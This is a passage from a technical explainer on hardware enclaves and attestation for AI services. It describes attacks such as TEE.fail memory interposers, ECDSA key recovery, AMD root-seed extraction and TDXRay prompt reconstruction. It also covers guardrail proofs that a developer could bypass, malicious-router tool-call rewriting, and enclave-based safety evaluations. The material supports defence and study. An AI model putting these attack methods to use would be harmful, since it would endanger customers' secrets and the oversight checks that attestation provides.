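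Attesting after the handshake also has problems. Jonathan Hoyland, who has formally analysed the mechanism it builds on, told the March meeting that repeated attestations on one connection don't necessarily come from the same device. Sardar thought measurements taken at run time should solve this, but the formal analysis was still under way. As of September 2026, the group had adopted only a document on use cases, according to the IETF's list of SEAT documents. Both protocol proposals were still individual drafts, so developers had no finished standard to follow.

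### What to check in a client

The client must not send secrets before it has verified the evidence. This is easy to get wrong when attestation follows the handshake, because the connection is already usable. According to the notes of the IETF's *SEAT* meeting in November 2025, Paul Wouters doubted that formal analysis could show how to keep an application from using the connection too early. TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds, without changes to the application or its TLS library. It attests that the server's contribution to the shared secret, gᵇ, came from inside the confidential VM.

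Reconnections need the same care as the first connection. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client resume an earlier session and send data with its first message, before the server has answered. The simplest policy for the bakery's software is to turn off both features and repeat the attestation on every new connection, including any that a networking library opens automatically after a fault.

The developer should then find out which value ties the evidence to the connection. If it is an exporter, the client has to compute X itself and compare it with the attested value. The gateway must also compute X from its own connection, because if the gateway put any value it received into user_data, an intruder could ask it to attest the X from the bakery's connection. A developer can test this by placing a proxy between client and gateway that terminates the client's TLS connection and forwards genuine evidence.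 The client should refuse to send the token. Repeating the test with a copy of the gateway's TLS signing key in the proxy shows whether the protection still works if that key leaks.

The measurements are enough for a customer who will accept any genuine enclave running the reviewed gateway, whoever owns the machine. The bakery has reason to check the owner too, because an intruder who owns the hardware has more ways to attack the enclave, and a contract may specify which company handles the token. Its software should therefore also check the certificate for the gateway company's domain name. On Nitro, it can also require the right PCR3 value, which depends on the name of the parent's role and so on the company's AWS account number, which is part of that name.

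## Physical and side-channel attacks on enclave hardware

Every check in the bakery's software relies on a signature that only genuine hardware should be able to produce. An attacker who obtains the signing key can claim any measurement, and reproducible builds, audits and strict key policies then no longer protect anything.

Suppose the gateway ran in a confidential VM, with the company's own key broker checking reports signed by Intel or AMD hardware. An intruder who reads the bakery's access token from memory has one token, which the bakery can cancel. An intruder who extracts the attestation key a can write their own report. They copy the approved measurement m from the company's public list, add a public key P whose private half they hold, and send the broker

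m, P, Sign(a, m ‖ P)

The signature is valid and the measurement is approved, so the broker encrypts the bakery's data key to P. It will do the same for every other customer's key. The reviewed gateway never ran, and the intruder can carry out the attack on a laptop without a TEE.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a key from an Intel server that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its status for a fully trusted machine. They exploited the way server processors encrypt memory. With k for the memory key,

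ciphertext = E(k, address, data)

so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Somebody watching the memory traffic can't decrypt it, but can see when a value repeats. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the older SGX on consumer processors resisted such attacks because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

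The researchers watched the traffic by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a DDR5 memory module and its slot. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system to make the secret pass through the observed module at the right moment.

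Repeated ciphertexts are enough to recover a signing key. Each signature in ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, needs a fresh secret number x. To speed up the arithmetic, software prepares a small table and looks up one entry for every few bits of x. With four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit x takes 64 look-ups. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched the later traffic against it, which gave them x. The private key a then follows from one signature (r, s) on a message with hash h, where n is a public constant:

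a = (s·x − h) / r  (mod n)

On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single key held by an Intel-signed enclave. With that key, the researchers could sign reports for either technology without running any TEE.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's newer ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a probe on the wiring. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its running time does not depend on the secret, but the ciphertexts still depended on it. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists AMD attestation keys among those extracted, but Chuang and colleagues describe extracting only the key of a program inside the VM.

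The researchers presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own and ran the workload with no protection, so they did not need to extract an Nvidia key. A measured program in the VM should detect this by checking which GPU it is connected to, but an attacker who can forge the Intel report does not have to run such a program.

The damage depended on how each service used its keys. Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, gave all its validators the same master key, so an attacker with one node's private key could obtain the master key and expose the whole network. The researchers also broke the guarantees of applications built on dstack, Phala's software kit for running containers in TDX.

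Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that no microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) could fix the encryption engine.

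Both companies had documented this exclusion years earlier, but customers often hear a broader promise. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), for example, says a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed, and the provider has physical access to every server it owns. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large provider to guard its buildings, but much less so for one who relies on attestation because they rent from an unknown operator they have no reason to trust.

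### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers had published two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory a few weeks before TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, was developed by some of the TEE.fail researchers and also relied on detecting repeated ciphertexts. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel said the attack was specific to third-generation Xeon processors, which were no longer its newest.

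Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory rather than only observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location (aliasing), so the attacker can reach protected memory through an address the processor does not guard. Intel (2025) confirms that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

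AMD had already added a defence against BadRAM, an earlier aliasing attack. Asad and colleagues write that current AMD firmware checks for aliases at startup and reports in the attestation that the check is complete. Battering RAM evades the check by switching on its aliases afterwards. The news site SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can patch the flaw, and that the researchers published everything needed to build the device.

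Intel says an optional integrity mode adds protection against aliasing on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Integrity checks detect altered memory, so they should not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail.

### Forging AMD reports without touching the machine

AMD signs SEV-SNP reports with a key that depends on the firmware version, so that a thief who breaks old firmware can't pose as a patched machine. The processor starts from a secret root seed, stored in fuses on the chip, and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form,

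s₂₅₅ = root seed,  s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅),  s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), …

and firmware at version v receives only sᵥ. Somebody who breaks version 20 can compute the values for versions 19 and below, but not for 21, because a hash can't be reversed. Anyone with the root seed can compute them all.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the AMD Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware. They then found that AMD had protected the seed's fuses against reading but not against writing, which let them work out the seed. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to install older firmware, both of which a malicious cloud operator would have.

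Requiring a minimum firmware version does not protect customers on Milan, because an attacker can sign a report claiming even the latest version. The fixes that Shen and Qin propose for the fuses involve the chip's hardware and its permanent start-up code. Shen and Qin have also published the attack's source code. They did not demonstrate the attack on the newer generations that AMD has since released. A customer who relies on AMD reports should ask which generation the provider uses and refuse Milan.

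Intel's older Gemini Lake chips have had a comparable problem. According to Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from them in March 2026, and no patch can fix this because the key is stored in fuses.

Updates can block some other attacks by a malicious host. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes how the main processor cores could alter AMD's Reverse Map Table, which guards against swapped memory pages, while the table was still being set up. The researchers used this to fake attestation and inject code into a confidential VM. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) broke the VM's integrity by manipulating the stack pointer, which marks where a running program's working data is. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for these flaws, so a verifier can reject machines that lack them.

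### TDXRay: reading prompts through the cache

An attacker may be able to recover a customer's prompts without forging or decrypting anything. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts from a confidential VM by observing which parts of its encrypted memory the VM used. The attack requires control of the host's software but no physical access.

Under Intel's TDX, the host can't read the VM's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the VM. The host can temporarily block pages to see which one the VM accesses next, and it can time its own memory accesses to tell which 64-byte pieces of memory the VM has just used.

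This reveals text because the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens before the model processes it, looks up each word fragment in a large table. Every fragment has a fixed place in the table, so the order in which the tokenizer visits those places reveals the prompt. The attacker learns where the entries are by sending their own prompts, which took about six hours in the test. What they learn stays valid until the program restarts. The attacker also has to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public even if the weights are secret.

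The researchers tested 500 single-sentence questions on each of two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and observed each question only once. They scored each result as

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

where "edits" is the number of single-character changes that turn the recovered text into the original. The average was 91.5% for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma, with 287 and 316 perfect recoveries. In a second test with invented customer profiles, they recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the prompts to Llama and 93.6% of those to Gemma.

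The test conditions favoured the attacker. The VM had one processor core and ran llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, and the scores are for an attacker who had already located the table entries. A busy server handling many prompts at once might give noisier results. But the researchers confirmed the leaks on three current Xeon processors, and a confidential GPU would not help, because tokenization normally happens on the main processor. The VM's attestation also stays valid, so a customer would not notice the attack.

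In the running example, the bakery's invoices could leak this way if its AI agent ran under TDX. The access token would not leak through the tokenizer, because the model never receives the token.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. Hornetz and colleagues built such a defence, a table whose look-ups all produce the same pattern of memory accesses. Look-ups took 52 to 369 times as long, but each still took only microseconds, far less than a model needs to answer a short prompt. The researchers also suggest a monitor inside the VM that raises an alarm when page faults or cache misses rise sharply. They notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, so customers can reasonably ask those companies how their tokenizers now handle the problem.

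The attack is specific to TDX, and the researchers did not test it on AMD hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP, but this does not mean AMD machines are immune.

Intel has also tried to stop single-stepping, in which the host pauses a VM after every instruction to observe it more precisely. *TDXploit* describes an attack that bypasses Intel's improved defence and stepped correctly more than 99.99% of the time. Hornetz and colleagues note that the attack is slow and easy to detect because each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds. They also note that Intel plans a fix.

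| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Was the platform current at disclosure? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX attestation key | No, third-generation Xeon | Physical security or new hardware |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Reading and writing of SGX memory | No, DDR4 machines | Physical security; integrity mode on newer Xeons |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation key; a program's signing key on AMD | Yes | Physical security or new hardware |
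| Shen and Qin's attack | Host administrator who can change firmware | AMD's root attestation seed | No, EPYC Milan | Refuse Milan chips |
| StackWarp | Host administrator | Control over how a program in the VM runs | Yes, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | AMD updates |
| TDXRay | Host administrator | Prompts | Yes, three Xeon generations | Changes to software in the VM |

An ordinary tenant who rents a VM on the same server but does not control the host cannot carry out any of these attacks. Hornetz and colleagues cite earlier work in which another program on the same machine extracted language-model tokens, but that work did not involve TEEs.

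### What is known about Nitro

None of these attacks targeted Nitro Enclaves. An attacker with a stolen Intel or AMD key can't forge a Nitro attestation document, because AWS signs those with its own keys. TDXRay assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor, but on Nitro AWS controls it, and Nitro customers already trust AWS. An intruder on the parent instance can't block the enclave's memory pages but may share part of the processor's cache with the enclave.

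Unmitigated Risk argues that Nitro avoided many of the problems of shared hardware because its hypervisor is minimal and each enclave has dedicated resources. This is a judgement about the design, and the lack of a Nitro attack among these papers doesn't prove that the hardware resists one. Researchers can solder probes to a second-hand Xeon server, but most Nitro machines are in AWS's own data centres, where outsiders can't experiment on them.

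Physical attacks might also work on Nitro. Many Nitro machines use Intel or AMD processors, and if their memory encryption is also deterministic, a technician with an interposer could see the same repeated ciphertexts. That might expose the tokens in the gateway's memory. Whether it could expose AWS's attestation key depends on where AWS stores and uses that key.

### Defences for whoever checks the evidence

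Verifiers should set a minimum firmware version and raise it whenever the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw. This stops attacks like RMPocalypse and StackWarp, but not TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine. Verifiers also shouldn't rely entirely on the manufacturer's rating of a machine. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 Intel's attestation still rated vulnerable SGX machines as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

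Revoking a machine's certificate helps once someone knows that its key has leaked, provided that verifiers check the revocation list. But a theft carried out with an interposer can go undetected, because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. On Milan, verifiers have to reject the chip itself, because the thief can derive any new key for it from the root seed. AWS instead relies on signing certificates that expire after three hours, so a thief would have to keep stealing new keys.

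Evidence of a machine's location addresses physical attacks more directly. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines in a form that works across TEE types. With a list of approved machines, the gateway company's broker would reject a report signed with a key taken from an attacker's own server. But it would accept one signed with a key taken from a listed machine, so the company is again trusting whoever guards those machines.

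The broker can also limit how much a forger obtains before anyone notices by capping the number of data keys it releases each day. Giving each customer a separate key isn't enough without a cap, because a forger can request the keys one by one. Suppose the company has 5,000 customers and its gateway normally requests 40 data keys a day. If the broker stops at 60 and alerts staff, a forger gets at most 1.2% of the keys on the first day. A cap doesn't protect a model owner in the same way, because a single data key decrypts the entire weight file. Model owners therefore have more reason to insist on approved machines in a known data centre.

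### The cryptography behind the signature

Even flawless hardware cannot protect attestation if an attacker can break the signature scheme. Asad and colleagues write that AMD signs its reports with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, and Nitro's 96-byte signatures are the size that this scheme produces. D'Onghia and Lioy warn that a large enough quantum computer could break such signatures by running Shor's algorithm, which would let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one and forge reports without touching a server. The measurements are safer because quantum computers weaken hash functions much less, and D'Onghia and Lioy still recommend SHA-384, which Nitro uses.

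Post-quantum replacement signatures exist but are larger. A signature in the ML-DSA standard takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes. If an attestation document and its certificates contained five signatures, their total size would grow from about 0.5 kB to between 12 and 23 kB. D'Onghia and Lioy cite a comparison in which FALCON was the most efficient scheme for remote attestation, with signatures of about 0.7 to 1.3 kB. They recommend designs that allow the signature algorithm to be changed, which is harder when the signing key comes from fuses in a chip.

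A future quantum computer might decrypt KMS replies that somebody records now, though it could not make KMS release a key today. KMS encrypts each data key to the enclave's RSA public key, and Shor's algorithm breaks RSA. The attacker would also have to break the TLS connection around the reply. A token cancelled years earlier would be worthless by then, but model weights might still be valuable.

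## AI systems that have run in real enclaves, and what was measured

The gateway in the running example is fictional, but researchers have run comparable AI systems in real enclaves and measured them. Two projects put software that serves AI agents into AWS Nitro enclaves, a third ran a small language model there, and a fourth ran one of Google's commercial models on a confidential GPU. Apple, Meta and Google have also built services for the public that process personal data in protected environments.

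### Proving that a safety filter ran

The developer of an online agent can advertise a safety filter but leave it switched off, and users can't tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes that the developer run the agent with an open-source guardrail, a program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and give users signed evidence that the guardrail handled the answer. The researchers tried this in a Nitro enclave on an m5.xlarge instance with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and reply to messages by itself.

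The measured image contains the guardrail and a wrapper program that stands between the agent and any language model. The developer's private part, such as the agent's instructions, enters after launch, so the developer does not have to publish it. For an input x and a response r, the wrapper requests an attestation document containing

H(x, r)

The user checks AWS's signature and the measurement, then hashes the text they sent and received and compares the result.

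Most of the AI ran outside the enclave. OpenClaw called GPT-5.1 over the internet, and one of the two guardrails, a content-safety model called Llama Guard 3, was accessed through OpenRouter's API. The other guardrail, a fact-checker called Loki, relied on web searches. The attestation therefore shows which services the wrapper calls and what it does with their replies. It does not show that OpenRouter's provider ran Llama Guard 3, so the user has to trust the outside services separately.

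| Task | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering factual questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation document took another 98 ms, and checking one took 5 ms. The researchers reported an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average 30%. These percentages are rough because each task includes calls to outside services whose speed varies. The enclave's ToxicChat answers took 778 ms longer on average, but their times had a standard deviation of 1,663 ms.

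The paper also reports that the enclave cost 18.5 times as much to run, at $0.192 an hour against $0.0104. The lower price is for a t3.micro instance with 1 GiB of memory, and the higher one is for an m5.xlarge with 16 GiB. Per GiB, the two cost almost the same, at 1.0 and 1.2 cents an hour, so the 18.5-fold difference mostly reflects the size of the machine. An enclave does need more memory than an ordinary program, because its kernel, libraries and files must all fit in memory, but a company whose agent already runs on a large instance would not see its bill rise 18-fold.

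To test the evidence, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as expected, because hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes. The tests show that the researchers implemented the checks correctly, but they did not cover a developer who leaves the guardrail running and bypasses it.

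Such a developer can study the open-source guardrail and craft an agent whose harmful answers pass it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail there, because the agent itself is not measured. The researchers suggest limiting the part that the developer keeps secret to text that cannot be executed.

Even without an attack, the guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims. A harmful answer that the guardrail misses still comes with a valid proof, and the researchers warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

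The agent also ran as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for evidence in the chat. That version hashes only the response, not the question. A dishonest developer could therefore take an attested "Yes, that is safe" from one conversation and present it as the answer to a different question.

### A router that cannot read what it forwards

OpenRouter and similar services decrypt each request, choose a provider and encrypt the request again, so whoever runs the router can read and change everything. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router called AEGIS that removes this ability from its own operator. They tested it against four attacks that a malicious operator could carry out:

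- rewriting a tool call, such as a shell command that a coding agent is about to run on a developer's computer
- replacing a software package in an install command with a malicious one that has a similar name
- making either change only when a chosen keyword or tool appears, so that testers see normal behaviour
- searching the traffic for passwords and keys.

AEGIS runs in a Nitro enclave and puts as little as possible inside it. The client's encrypted connection ends in the enclave, which forwards requests and responses unchanged. The untrusted host handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account. It can name a destination only by a label, which the enclave looks up in a table in its measured image. With three valid entries in the table, the host can influence the destination by at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per request, and the client has had a chance to audit each destination.

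A small client-side program called a sidecar checks the measurement, a nonce and the enclave's certificate before it sends anything. It also requires the release to appear in a public transparency log. Some earlier attested gateways let clients check a signature after the response arrives, when the router already has the prompt.

All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The researchers also modelled the protocol in ProVerif, and removing any one of six checks from the model broke at least one of the security properties they had proved. Both the proofs and the tests rely on the enclave hardware being secure, since physical attacks and processor side channels were out of scope. They also rely on an honest provider, because AEGIS would deliver a provider's malicious tool call intact.

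The relay code is 851 lines long, which makes it practical to audit. By a broader count applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source enclave gateway has 10,434. The researchers planted ten flaws in the code and asked two AI coding agents to look for them. OpenAI's Codex found eight, Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but the test covered only flaws the researchers had thought of. An auditor also has to trust the enclave toolkit, the base image and the compiler, which are not included in the 851 lines.

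AEGIS added a median of 5.7 ms to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7 ms, so the enclave accounts for 2.0 ms. The delay grew to 52 ms for a 1 MB request and 183 ms for a 4 MB one, because every byte has to cross the enclave's boundary and go through encryption. Opening an attested session took another 12 ms. These figures come from a test image connected to a local stand-in for the provider, so they exclude internet delays.

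With the real image, the researchers sent 100 requests through each of OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini. All 300 succeeded, with median times of 902 to 1,175 ms, so 6 ms is less than 1% of a typical call. The guardrail system's overhead was much higher, at 25 to 38%, but its researchers ran a whole agent through several proxies and timed its calls over the internet. Both percentages depend on the system and how it was tested, so a designer can't assume Nitro would add the same overhead to another system.

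The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which may reveal text. Models usually send an answer one token at a time, so message sizes reveal the length of each token, and researchers have previously reconstructed answers from such lengths. A router's operator is well placed to do this because it can collect training examples for the reconstruction model through its own provider accounts. The prototype doesn't pad messages to the same size. The enclave could do so, and the operator could not turn the padding off without changing the measurement. The attestation covers the enclave's certificate but no secret from the connection itself, so a leaked TLS key could still allow a relay attack.

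### Testing a model while both sides keep their secrets

A safety test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions, because they may end up in the model's training data. Evaluators therefore want to keep their questions private, and developers want to keep their weights private. With an enclave, each side can send its secret to a machine that neither can inspect.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave was a confidential container on Microsoft Azure, with AMD's SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100.

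The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone involved on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest of the time proposing, reviewing and approving the code. The trial used only five rows of data and a tiny model, so it could not show how much the machine time would grow in a real evaluation.

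Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, took the idea further by connecting the test to the model that people later use. (Their project is separate from the similarly named 2026 design for auditing secret source code.) It has three steps:

1. Prepare: if the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and attests that the smaller version came from the original.
2. Audit: the developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation.
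3. Use: another enclave loads a model with the audited hash. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in a Nitro enclave. Because the enclave had only CPU cores and limited memory, the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summaries, multiple-choice knowledge questions and toxic messages. They then repeated the tests outside the enclave.

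| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10% slower. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because the parent instance needs its own cores, so giving the enclave four cores meant renting a machine with eight. Running without a GPU slows generation much more. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes nearly two minutes.

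The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this is for the four-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). With the enclave, the cost is $5.80, about 48 times that of the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they have not measured this.

The compressed model scored about as well inside the enclave as outside, and the researchers attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model generates text. The model on the GPU was more accurate because its weights were uncompressed and it had a different limit on the length of text it could process. The protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model and then offer the original to users, who would see a score that belongs to a slightly different model. The compressed model gave fewer correct answers here, but on another test it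 might look safer than the original.

The evaluation covered speed, cost and scores, but did not include attempts to cheat. The published protocol leaves out protection against replayed messages, which a real service would need. In the pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although according to the accompanying text the attestation covers all three. Anyone who builds the system from the pseudocode has to add the score to the signed data, or someone could change the auditor's result after the enclave signs.

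### A commercial model and private questions

In 2026 Google let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights it does not publish, inside a hardware enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, calls this the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark from each other.

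The model ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX and one Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the exchange of code and the approvals. AVERI encrypted its questions before sending them, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. The paper reports no safety scores or timings. Its figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot.

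The August announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. OpenMined also wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that Google DeepMind could not see them. The technical paper gives three reasons to be cautious about this claim.

The first is the part of Gemini's software that could not be restricted to the approved list of functions. Google told AVERI about this part, and AVERI accepted it, but the enclave's evidence does not rule out that it contains an instruction to copy the questions to Google.

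Another gap is that an evaluator cannot independently confirm that the released operating system, Google's Confidential Space, came from its published source code. Google publishes the source and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process, but individual builds are not reproducible because each uses private signing keys as an input.

The verification also depended on Google's services, although in the paper's general design each participant checks the evidence without relying on a central service.

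These gaps are more serious together than separately. The paper's privacy argument depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from the model's owner. The arrangement still makes an accidental leak much less likely, since the questions don't pass through Google's ordinary interface and logs, but it gives much weaker protection against a deliberate effort by Google to see them.

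The researchers want to extend the method to groups of many GPUs, which the largest models need, and to software that hides a model's internal structure. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

### How the secrets reached the enclaves

In none of these systems did a key service release a secret on the strength of an attestation document.

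| System | Secret | How it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail proof | The developer's private agent | The developer loaded it after launch |
| AEGIS | The user's request | The user's sidecar checked the attestation, then sent it |
| AEGIS | The credential for the model provider | The untrusted host supplied it with each request |
| Llama 3.1 benchmarks | Weights, test code and questions | Each owner checks the attestation, then encrypts to the enclave's public key |
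| 2024 pilot | None; public stand-ins | Over an encrypted channel, with attestation checked by Microsoft and Nvidia services |
| Gemini pilot | Weights and questions | Over encrypted connections, with attestation checked by Google's service |

In most cases, the owners or their software checked the evidence and then sent the secret themselves. This suits a one-time evaluation with both sides present, but it would not suit the gateway, whose enclave loses its private key when it restarts. Every customer would then have to check a new attestation document and resend their access token. AWS KMS removes the need for this because it can check the new enclave at any time.

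AEGIS uses its enclave to hide users' requests, and leaves the credentials for the model providers with the host. Its operator owns those accounts, so it loses nothing when its host holds the credentials. In the running example, the secret that matters most is the bakery's token, which the gateway company's host must never see. Xie and colleagues mention, only as a possible extension, encrypting provider keys under a key that the enclave holds, which would let one router serve customers who don't trust each other.

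### Services for the public

Google's Private AI Compute does make a key service depend on attestation. It lets phones send AI tasks that are too demanding for the device to Google's cloud. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed it for Google on behalf of NCC Group and describe how a request becomes readable:

1. The phone's software has a built-in public key and sets up an encrypted session that only the matching private key can open.
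2. Keystore, Google's internal key service, holds the private key.
3. A front-end server in an enclave sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. If the attestation is valid, Borg Prime issues a signed token that expires after a limited time.
4. The server presents the token to Keystore, which then performs the decryption on its behalf.

The server then passes the request through other enclaves to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The sequence resembles the gateway's, but Google runs every part of it. If Google made Borg Prime issue a false token, a modified server could read users' data, and only the relay that hides their internet addresses would still offer some protection.

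The reviewers spent 100 person-days on the project in 2025. They found that somebody might identify users by timing traffic through that relay, but rated this attack as hard to exploit. They also found that attackers could overload parts of the system and that the encrypted session did not cover the full record of its set-up messages, and rated both problems as low risk. Overall, they judged that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that data could be exposed if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so". They thought this was unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the readable data.

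As of November 2025, Google published a hash of each server program in a public ledger before using it, so outsiders could see that it had committed to certain programs. They could not confirm which ones had handled a request, because Google did not yet let them inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to. The review also excluded the AMD-based enclave platform and the phone apps.

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages on machines with AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential GPUs. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps public logs of the approved enclave images and of hashes of the prompts given to the model, and Fastly runs a relay between users and Meta. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help to hide an entry from these logs.

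A separate 12-week review before the launch found more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high in severity. One was the unmeasured setting that could have let an insider run malicious code. Trail of Bits describes three others that would have left the attestation looking valid:

- The hypervisor could give the virtual machine a false description of its hardware, including invented devices with access to protected memory. Meta added a start-up program that verifies these descriptions.
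- WhatsApp accepted the firmware version that the machine reported about itself, so hacked old firmware could pose as new. It now checks the version in AMD's signed certificate.
- The attestation had no fresh value from the client. After breaking into one enclave once, an attacker could have reused its evidence and keys on a fake server indefinitely. Meta added the client's TLS nonce, which stops this reuse, though later researchers found that a nonce alone does not stop relay attacks.

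Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the report. Outsiders still could not fully reproduce the virtual machine's image from source. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. It recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves, which would have caught many of the flaws.

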